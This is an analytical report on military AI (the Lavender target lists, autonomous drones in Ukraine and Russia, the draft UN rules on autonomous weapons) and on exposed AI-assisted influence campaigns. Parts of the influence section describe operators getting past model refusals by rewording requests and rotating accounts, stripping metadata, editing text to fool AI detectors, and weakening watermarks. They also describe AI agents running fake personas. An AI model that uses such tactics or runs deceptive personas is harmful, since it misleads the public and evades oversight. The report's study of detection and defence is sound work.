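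According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. Lowering the score threshold would make the list longer.

The dataset reportedly also included some civil defence workers. Software trained on such data may give high scores to other civil defence workers because they have similar contacts and movements. Checking its results against the same data wouldn't reveal the mistake.

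Early in the war, according to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the software had picked someone. One source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm the target was a man. Another, whom Common Dreams identified only as B., also described checks of "just a few seconds".

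Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly a week's work for five officers. At ten minutes a name, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or a week's work for some 150 officers. That is a lot for one intelligence unit but probably not for an army at war, so the short checks seem to reflect priorities as well as a shortage of staff. The officers said the checks were short because the list was very long and most people on it were of low importance.

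This calculation shows only the scale of the task. The list had 37,000 names at its longest, and the reports don't show that the army reviewed or attacked everyone on it. The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of the time he usually took, not a measured average.

The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If this means that 10% of the names on the list were wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who weren't militants. The list could be much worse if the figure measures something else. Gaza had about two million people, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them would add some 20,000 wrong names, more than half of such a list.

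Checking that the target is male catches a mistake only if the software has picked a woman. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, an officer who carefully checked every name would remove those 370 and still approve the other 3,330. The share of wrong names would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

Lavender reportedly worked alongside other software. The Conversation describes Habsora, which proposed buildings and facilities to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families. If Lavender picked the wrong man, Where's Daddy? could therefore lead a strike to his family's house even if it tracked him correctly.

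### What the Israeli army disputes

The Israeli army confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny in its statement that Lavender exists.

Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, since they also described people approving each target. The disagreement is about what the approval involved, and "humans decide" could describe a two-hour investigation or a glance at a name.

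The army itself has said that it uses AI in targeting, but the length of the list, the error rate and the 20 seconds come only from anonymous testimony. Fortune noted that it could not verify this testimony. Many outlets repeated the figures, but articles that all rely on the same investigation don't confirm them.

The officers' testimony still deserves some weight, because they described their own conduct unflatteringly and more than one mentioned checks that lasted seconds. They might have held a grudge or seen only part of the process, but their general account of a long list and brief checks seems more reliable than any of the exact figures. The army could test that account quite easily if its software recorded when an officer opened each name, when he approved it and how often he refused.

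### How drones in Ukraine finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so both sides use terminal guidance to finish attacks on targets that an operator has already marked.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Ukrainian scouts had seen signs that a Russian drone team was moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but both drones crashed after Russian jamming cut their links. A third pilot, Lipa, used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map, and Lipa then handed control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact as it neared the ground but still hit the outer wall. Another drone filmed the strike. It's unclear whether the explosion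 hurt any Russian soldiers.

Terminal guidance also helps when nobody is jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave an example in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. The Hornet, a strike drone, is linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite, breaking the link just as the drone attacks.

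These drones are semi-autonomous, but the operator may still lose the ability to call off an attack. One Ukrainian package guides a drone through its last 500 metres, which takes 20 seconds at 90 kilometres an hour. If the link is down and a bus stops beside the target during those 20 seconds, nobody can call off the attack.

Descriptions of these products often leave unclear where human choice ends. With the TFL-1 module, made by the company The Fourth Law, the drone's operator clearly selects a target before the software locks on. Ukraine's defence ministry says that another company's drone, the LITAVR, identifies the target and guides itself to it. That could mean that the drone recognises a target the operator has marked, or that it looks for one by itself.

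Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian airbases and reported hitting 41 aircraft. It said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along planned routes, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and routes in advance, and parked bombers are easy to tell apart from civilian objects. But if the software chose which aircraft to hit, those drones briefly operated as autonomous weapons.

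### The claimed gain in hits

Systems with such guidance can often achieve their objectives with one or two drones per target "rather than eight or nine", according to Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who used to advise the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense quotes her in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

If those are average numbers of drones for each successful attack, a single drone succeeds about 11% to 13% of the time without such guidance and 50% to 100% of the time with it. A gain like this is plausible, because jamming defeats many ordinary drones shortly before impact. But "often" could still mean that many attempts fail, and the figure doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Commanders may give the newest drones to their best crews, or save them for targets that are easy to recognise.

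A hit shows only that the drone reached the object the operator marked. If the operator mistook a farmer's truck for a military one, better guidance makes the farmer more likely to die.

### Drones that choose the target

Claims about Russian drones that choose their own targets became more specific in 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer from the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese-made board. OODA Loop quotes a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, calling another Russian drone, the MS001, "a digital predator" that picks the most valuable target it can find.

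Both claims come from named officials or agencies on one side of the war, and phrases like Klochkov's are meant to alarm. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, was more sceptical, writing in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator.

The evidence has since become stronger. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, reports that V2Us from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. Without it, nobody could have approved a target after launch. In April 2026, Bondar concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. She relied on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2Us and on their behaviour in combat, where they appeared to select targets independently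 and coordinate in groups using visual markings. Her wider research drew on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The best evidence that a drone selects its own targets is software that recognises types of target, together with a flight in which the drone turned towards an object nobody had marked. A missing antenna isn't enough by itself, because a drone without one could fly to coordinates entered before launch and explode there, as cruise missiles have done for decades. A camera isn't enough either, since the drone might use it only to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images.

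### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Some of that evidence exists for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian experts thought the drone had chosen its final target.

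The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Drones of this kind that struck the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck held unencrypted data, in which the experts found images of the terrain, which could have kept the drone on course, and code that showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that operators sent it to the station and that the software then looked for something like a propane tank.

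The experts and officials behind these findings work for a country at war with Russia. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the three civilians. TechRadar cautioned in July that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained. Nvidia has since confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The company said it doesn't sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely. We still depend on the Ukrainian experts for information about the code.

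Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough.

It's also debatable whether the Molniya was fully autonomous. Meduza used that phrase, while McAuliffe described "partial autonomy" because people had picked the general area. If the operators had decided to hit the tanks at this particular station, those tanks might count as a "specific target group" under the US directive, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. If they loaded the category "propane tank" and let the drone attack whichever one it found, it was autonomous. The classification depends on what the operators intended, which is hard to determine from wreckage.

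These people may have been killed by a navigation failure rather than by the software's choice. The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its intended target. With better navigation, it might have reached the propane tanks and possibly done more harm. Somebody had also decided to send an armed drone to a place where civilians fill their cars. That person could have been named and prosecuted even if the drone had needed no further instructions, so this looks more like an attack whose planners did not care who was there than a responsibility gap.

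Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that its forces had also tested AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. When Meduza's article appeared, no deaths from those attacks had been reported. McAuliffe also mentions reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, but people may have programmed them in advance, in which case the drones didn't select their own targets. Fedorov was describing his own side's weapons, so he had a reason to advertise them, but he had no reason to invent a practice that many governments want to ban.

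### How widespread they are

Activists cited in a November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by WFTV, said that armies had in some cases, but not widely, deployed drones that can strike independently. This is fairly credible, because campaigners for a ban have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread. A joint statement published earlier that month by Human Rights Watch (2026) said only that reports of testing, integration and deployment were growing.

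McAuliffe writes that there are no reliable numbers, but that drones with AI functions seem to be a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have used. Most of those act on their own only when navigating or finishing an attack. VTC News reports that drones flown entirely by people remain the most numerous and cause most of the casualties.

Use of these drones is growing quickly, though. By the spring of 2025, the Bumblebee's maker had counted more than 1,000 combat flights, and pilots later said the total had risen several times over. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian industry figure, citing the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, said the use of drones with autonomy had grown tenfold in six months. He counted navigation, detection, tracking and the decision to attack as separate elements of autonomy, so the increase could consist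 almost entirely of drones that follow a target a person has chosen.

Experts also use the word "autonomous" in ways that obscure how much drones can do without an operator. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought it was too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because an operator would still guide the drone to the right area. The drone could then search for and identify the target independently, he said. If it then attacked that target, it would be an autonomous weapon under the UN definition, because choosing the area doesn't count as choosing the target.

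The known cases are probably an undercount. Ukraine often learns about a new Russian system when a drone lands or fails to explode, which happens every two or three weeks, according to LB.ua's interviewee. A drone that works as intended destroys most of the evidence. People on the ground also can't tell whether an operator or a computer is steering a drone towards them.

Reports from other wars contain even less information about who chooses the targets. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, March 2026) lists Sudan, along with Ukraine and Gaza, as a place where armed forces have used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons. This is evidence that the weapons were used, but not that they attacked without human approval.

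### Approval under volume and speed

If the anonymous officers are right, the people who approved the names Lavender produced were formally in the loop but had little real control. Lavender still doesn't count as an autonomous weapon, because it only proposes targets.

An army can lose control in this way without anyone deciding to remove the human. Suppose an officer receives ten proposed targets a day and spends 30 minutes on each, or five hours in total. New software then proposes 900 targets a day. In the same five hours, he can spend only 20 seconds on each. He still approves every strike and the written procedure has not changed, but he no longer has time for the review that the procedure assumes.

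Drone operators could also end up confirming attacks they have little time to check. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and sees autonomy as a way for one person to run several drones, making fewer decisions for each. If ten drones reach their targets within the same two minutes, an operator who has to confirm every attack has an average of 12 seconds for each. If he also loses some of the video links, he may confirm targets he can hardly see.

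Commanders can prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of time or evidence for each approval and limiting the number of targets to what the staff can check. Some of the software's proposals would then go unused. An army that bought the software to strike more targets will find that hard to accept, especially if enemy drones are attacking its troops.

### Testing the case for precision

The military case for these tools is stronger than their critics sometimes acknowledge. If an army needs eight or nine ordinary drones to hit one target, seven or eight land elsewhere, and some of those may injure people. With one or two guided drones, at most one misses. Software that searches more intelligence than an analyst can read might also find evidence that someone is a civilian, if the army uses it to look for such evidence.

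LB.ua's interviewee, a developer, went further and said that good automatic detection works much better than a person, but he gave no figures. In the published results for Maven, soldiers were still better than the software at identifying tanks. Newer software may be better than soldiers, but tests would be needed to show that.

Even a gain in precision could lead to more deaths if armies use it to attack more often. Suppose an army has 800 drones and chooses the wrong target 5% of the time. If it needs eight drones per hit, it hits 100 targets, five of them wrong, and 700 drones miss. If guidance reduces that to an average of 1.5 drones per hit, it hits about 533 targets, 27 of them wrong, and 267 drones miss. Far fewer drones go astray, but the army hits more than five times as many people or buildings that it should not have attacked. Whether civilians are safer depends on how dangerous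 the misses were and on whether the army would otherwise have used something worse, such as unguided artillery.

To find out, an army would have to record what it meant to hit in every attack, who or what chose the target, how long a person spent on it, what the weapon struck and whom it harmed. It could then compare similar attacks with and without the software. To test terminal guidance, a unit that has drones with and without it could assign them at random to missions that suit either, so that better results couldn't be put down to the best crews getting the best drones. A unit deciding which kind to order would have its own reasons to run this test.

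Target lists need a different test. Investigators could draw approved names at random and examine each case thoroughly, without knowing whether software or an analyst had proposed the name. If about 10% of the names were wrong, a sample of 400 would measure the error rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. The army would also have to publish how many people it attacked, or at least tell an outside body, because the error rate alone can't show how many civilians died.

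An inquiry into civilian deaths in the 2026 war on Iran would need the same kind of records. Neither an army's ownership of targeting software nor an officer's signature shows whether the software helped select a particular building. Investigators would have to find out where the target first entered the system, how old the information about it was, and what the person who approved it could see. Outdated data can lead to a missile strike on the wrong building with or without AI, but when software turns old entries into a long list of targets, people have less time to notice the error.

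## Exposed influence campaigns

Most of what we know about covert AI influence campaigns comes from AI companies that caught customers running them, leaked documents, and researchers who noticed something odd about a website. An AI company can read the instructions an operator gave its model, and those instructions are unusually good evidence of intent. But the company also chooses which cases to publish, and it wants to look vigilant without making its product look dangerous.

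### How investigators judge reach

Investigators often compare campaigns using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far a campaign's material spreads.

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without real communities picking it up.
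3. It appears on several platforms, and real communities pick it up.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Investigators can usually see where a story appeared but rarely whom it convinced, so the scale measures where stories appear. Because it doesn't count people, an article that 200 people read on a regional news site can put a campaign in Category Four, while a post that 150,000 people see within one community leaves it in Category One.

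### A hundred personas for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used the company's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. The operator gave each account a persona with political views. The service used Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, and to write the comments. Automating these choices is part of what separates an AI-run campaign from an AI-assisted one.

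The accounts promoted or attacked European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the clients apparently had different aims. Anthropic thought the material resembled that of state campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though no post went viral. The count of real accounts includes any stranger whose post a bot commented on, even if nobody read the comment. The operator wanted accounts that lasted, so the lack of a viral post doesn't prove the campaign failed. It is unknown whether any reader changed their mind.

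### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, was set up in 2010 by an institute linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Defense One (2025). Goldstein and Benson released leaked company files through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to run personas tailored to individual targets. They also list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

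Sources differ in how confidently they describe GoLaxy's use of this system. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company was already running such operations. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported only that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Defense One noted that direct Chinese government control of the company has not been publicly confirmed. GoLaxy denied the allegations, but a section about its government relationships disappeared from its website after The New York Times asked for comment.

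The deletions look suspicious, but internal documents can describe what a company hopes to sell as well as what it has done. Lawfare lists Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election among the targets. DeepSeek has existed only since 2023, so any 2020 operation in Hong Kong must have used older technology. A dossier on a member of Congress doesn't show that a persona ever contacted that member. To judge the campaign's reach, investigators would need the accounts' posts and the replies to them.

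### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Its operators had started using AI that September. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the campaign before and after this change, drawing on 22,889 articles.

Before the switch, the site mostly copied articles word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. Afterwards, the operators used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they requested. They also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

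After the switch, the site's daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, and its range of topics widened. The earlier level is based on the site's busier months before the switch, because output dropped just beforehand and including that lull would have exaggerated the gain. Wack and colleagues still can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site switched to AI. Both sets of articles were persuasive, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site about equally credible. AI seems to have made propaganda cheaper to produce without making each article more convincing.

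The operators controlled the articles' slant but had only loose control over what the site published, because they apparently didn't read all of it. Some articles still contained the model's comments, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

The campaign reached a large real audience with a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media, which would probably put the campaign in Category Five. But this was one of more than a dozen carefully invented stories, and the mass of rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine. The case doesn't show that AI made the yacht story more persuasive.

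### The campaigns exposed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence campaigns and rates eight of them. OpenAI rated two more in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and a China-linked campaign called "Tech and Tariffs" in a separate report. The table lists the twelve rated campaigns by category.

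| Campaign | What it produced or ran | Audience found | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | None beyond fake accounts and local influencers | 1 | Anthropic |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Posts on one platform | No sign of breakout | 1 | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
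| Turkish firm targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | No sign of breakout | 2 | Anthropic |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Fake personas and a cloned activist | Its own media outlets; engagement unknown | 2 | Anthropic |
| Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | Sympathetic channels, mostly Iranian | 3 | Anthropic |
| Pro-Awami League news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Videos on several channels; no wider audience found | 3 | Anthropic |
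| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Several platforms; policy impact unconfirmed | 3 | Anthropic |
| Fake think tank run from Russia | Posts promoting its website | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Radio listeners and local news readers | 4 | Anthropic |
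| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Few reactions on Facebook; regional news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Likely Russian articles about Africa | Commentary under an invented scholar's name | About 3,000 followers on one page; African news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |

None of the twelve reached Category Five or Six. Four had fairly clear access to a real audience: the radio campaign, the two that placed articles on news sites and, unless its followers were fake, the think tank's Telegram network. The Iranian state campaign may be a fifth, because more than 100 domestic channels carried its material. There is little or no evidence that the other seven had a real audience.

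Anthropic did not rate one case, in which staff and contractors used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media outlets, including RT and Sputnik, which already had audiences. One Telegram post matching this material drew about 2,000 views, and other text went on air.

An example from OpenAI's February report suggests that a post's reach depends more on the account's following than on the writing. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six X accounts each published one of them. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827.

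OpenAI also has a stake in some of the debates it investigates. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, likely from China, that targeted arguments about AI. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. The evidence may be sound, but outside researchers should check it, particularly when an AI company links criticism of AI to a foreign government.

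### How automated the real campaigns were

In their October 2026 study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues arrange AI campaigns on four levels:

1. People use AI to produce content.
2. People direct many synthetic personas.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

Most of the exposed campaigns fit the first or second level. The Kenyan operator, for example, chose the topic, talking points and hashtags before asking Claude for 50 posts. The Bangladeshi operator's software scheduled videos about a month ahead, so the campaign could have continued for a week without him, but scheduling alone didn't adapt it to viewers.

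Parts of the third level are already in use. The 2025 service let a model decide how to respond to individual posts. The exiled Iranian opposition's shared agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session, though a committee still approved material. Schroeder and colleagues similarly conclude that the components of AI swarms are emerging, but that wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms remains unproven.

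They also warn that Africa's many languages may not protect it from influence campaigns. Models often write poorly in these languages, which makes an account posing as a local easier to recognise, but moderation and detection software also works less well in them. A campaign's operators can also hire a local speaker or switch to French or English.

### From the laboratory to an electorate

In experiments, AI looks very persuasive, while most exposed campaigns look almost harmless. These findings are compatible because a campaign's average effect also depends on how many people it reaches:

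average shift = share of people who have a conversation × shift per conversation

If a conversation moves attitudes by 10 points and 1% of the target population has one, the average shift across that population is 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average shift is then 0.04 points.

Even 1% of voters is hard to reach by messaging strangers. In a country with 20 million voters, that means conversations with 200,000 people. If 2% of strangers reply, the campaign has to contact 10 million people. With 1,000 accounts that each contact 50 people a day, that would take 200 days, giving platforms plenty of time to notice.

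Advertising could raise the share. OpenAI's February report describes scammers in Cambodia who placed social media ads aimed at Indonesian men and sent those who clicked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. A political campaign could copy the method, but fewer people would probably click on an ad to discuss an election commission.

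A campaign could also impersonate a real person. The exiled Iranian opposition's operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. His contacts apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. People are more likely to answer someone they know, but each stolen identity gives access to only a limited circle.

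The same number of conversations would matter more if they were concentrated in a few places. Malaysia has 222 parliamentary constituencies, and the platform aimed at its voters built a profile of every constituency. If our 20 million voters were divided equally among that many constituencies, holding all 200,000 conversations in ten of them would reach about 22% of the voters there and shift the average attitude by 2.2 points. That could matter in a close race, although a shift in attitudes may not produce an equal shift in votes, and reaching so many people in one place would be difficult.

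The largest potential audience may be people who already talk to commercial chatbots by choice. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on this material made open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. Influencing a popular chatbot this way could affect far more than 1% of a population, though each conversation would probably have much less effect than one with a chatbot built to persuade.

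Reaching a huge audience doesn't prove that a campaign had a large effect. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's 2016 operation in the United States reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still debate its impact.

### Overstated threat or undetected success?

The exposed campaigns can be read as evidence that the threat is overstated. Russia's 2016 operation needed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. The French agency's network published nearly 9,000 articles through a single Claude account but got little engagement. AI removes much of the work of writing, but attracting readers is still hard. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, so the typical campaign it caught may have been even less impressive.

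Alternatively, the successful campaigns may be the ones nobody caught. An operator who hides well, or runs a model on private machines, is less likely to appear in a company's report. Some campaigns may also have failed only because investigators stopped them early. Anthropic says it disrupted the French network before the network could build a real audience, so its low engagement is weak evidence of what it could have achieved.

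It seems unlikely that many campaigns are winning mass audiences unnoticed, because a story that reaches millions leaves public posts that journalists can trace, as they did with the yachts. There is much less evidence about private conversations, and a campaign that persuades a few thousand people in closed groups could go undetected for a long time.

Investigators could estimate how many influence campaigns they miss by comparing independently compiled lists. Suppose one team finds 40 campaigns and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's campaigns. If it also found 30% of all campaigns, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together missed 42. But companies share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out campaigns that neither team could have found.

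### What model providers can stop

A model provider may see a campaign before the public does, because operators use the model to plan it and write the material. The provider can refuse requests, close accounts and pass evidence to others. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

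Refusals and bans mostly slow operators down rather than stop them. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's operators, they negotiated milder wording and kept building. Providers also can't track a campaign once its material leaves their service, so they depend on outsiders. Anthropic found the radio campaign after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI.

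Open-weight models weaken this control further. Their developers can train them to refuse certain requests, but can't close the account of someone who runs their own copy. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI learned about this effort only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

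### What platforms can remove

Social media platforms can act against a campaign regardless of which model wrote its posts, because they can see who manages a page, when accounts log in and which accounts behave alike. One Facebook page in the Argentine campaign claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the campaign about Africa and banned the Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets.

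But a platform sees only part of a campaign that also uses other services, and it can't remove an article from a newspaper's website. Platforms also differ in how much they do. In a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload, Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts while X took "minimal action", according to researchers quoted in Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Legal duties could narrow these differences, but Axios reported in 2025 that the US government was pulling back from efforts to expose influence campaigns.

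### Provenance marks and detectors

Provenance marks are records attached to an image or video file that show where it came from and how it was edited. They help honest publishers prove that their material is genuine. A covert operator can remove the mark or avoid it by taking a screenshot, and Anthropic found operators stripping metadata before they delivered their work. As long as many genuine images also lack marks, a missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is fake.

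Developers can also put a statistical watermark in text. In one method, software uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and nudges the model towards one half. A watermarked text might take 60% of its words from the favoured half, compared with about 50% for ordinary text. Ordinary text would reach 60% by chance about 0.3% of the time in a 200-word article, but about 21% of the time in a 25-word post. Short posts are therefore hard to identify individually, and rewriting them with another model can weaken the mark. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out.

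Detectors that look for the style of AI writing have similar trouble. In two of the campaigns that OpenAI exposed, operators removed em-dashes to make their text look human, in one case leaving a garbled article on a Ghanaian news site. Many genuine users also write with AI, so finding AI text doesn't prove that an account is fake. If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are fake, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts will flag almost 10,000 of them.

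Evidence of coordination is often more useful. The French network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and a shared deployment linked them to one operator. A more careful operator could vary the timing and wording and host each site separately, but that takes more work, and the sites would still need readers.

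## What the rules require and whom they bind

AI companies and platforms remove influence campaigns partly under policies they wrote themselves and can change. Armies have similar freedom with autonomous weapons because, although international humanitarian law binds them whatever weapon they use, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments set a 2028 deadline for writing an instrument, which may not be binding.

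### The limits in the December 2025 draft

The rolling text that the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. It also lists measures that states should take to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control":

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the attack is legal, with due regard for ethical considerations.
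- The people responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human, even by learning during the mission. A munition sent to find tanks may not teach itself to attack trucks.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it destroys or disables itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

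Tight limits can prevent many wrong strikes, as with the munition searching for vehicles near a town.

But the draft sets no numerical limits, so each army decides for itself whether a limit such as three days over 500 square kilometres is tight enough. Because the clause says "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after 30 minutes satisfies it even if nobody can communicate with the munition during that time. This is reasonable, since jamming can cut communications, but it means the officer may have no way to call off an attack.

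Under other clauses, states should test weapons realistically, train operators, provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias, and they must ensure that individuals can be held accountable. The draft is weakest on the time and information needed to decide. It covers only weapons that attack without further approval, so it does not apply to an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name on a software-generated list. For the weapons it does cover, the time that matters comes before launch, but the draft does not specify how long a commander should spend on the decision or how recent her intelligence should be.

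### What states cut before they adopted it

By July 2026, the draft also required the weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC valued this provision because it turned the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into requirements engineers could use. Traceability, for example, would help investigators reconstruct why a weapon hit a bus.

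On 3 September, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that told states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

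More cuts followed the next day. States adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The table compares the versions and relies on Human Rights Watch's account for what the final one omitted.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Included | Included | Included |
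| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Design and development of weapons | Included | Included | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | Included | Included | Removed |
| Law that use must comply with | International law, especially humanitarian law | The same | Humanitarian law only |

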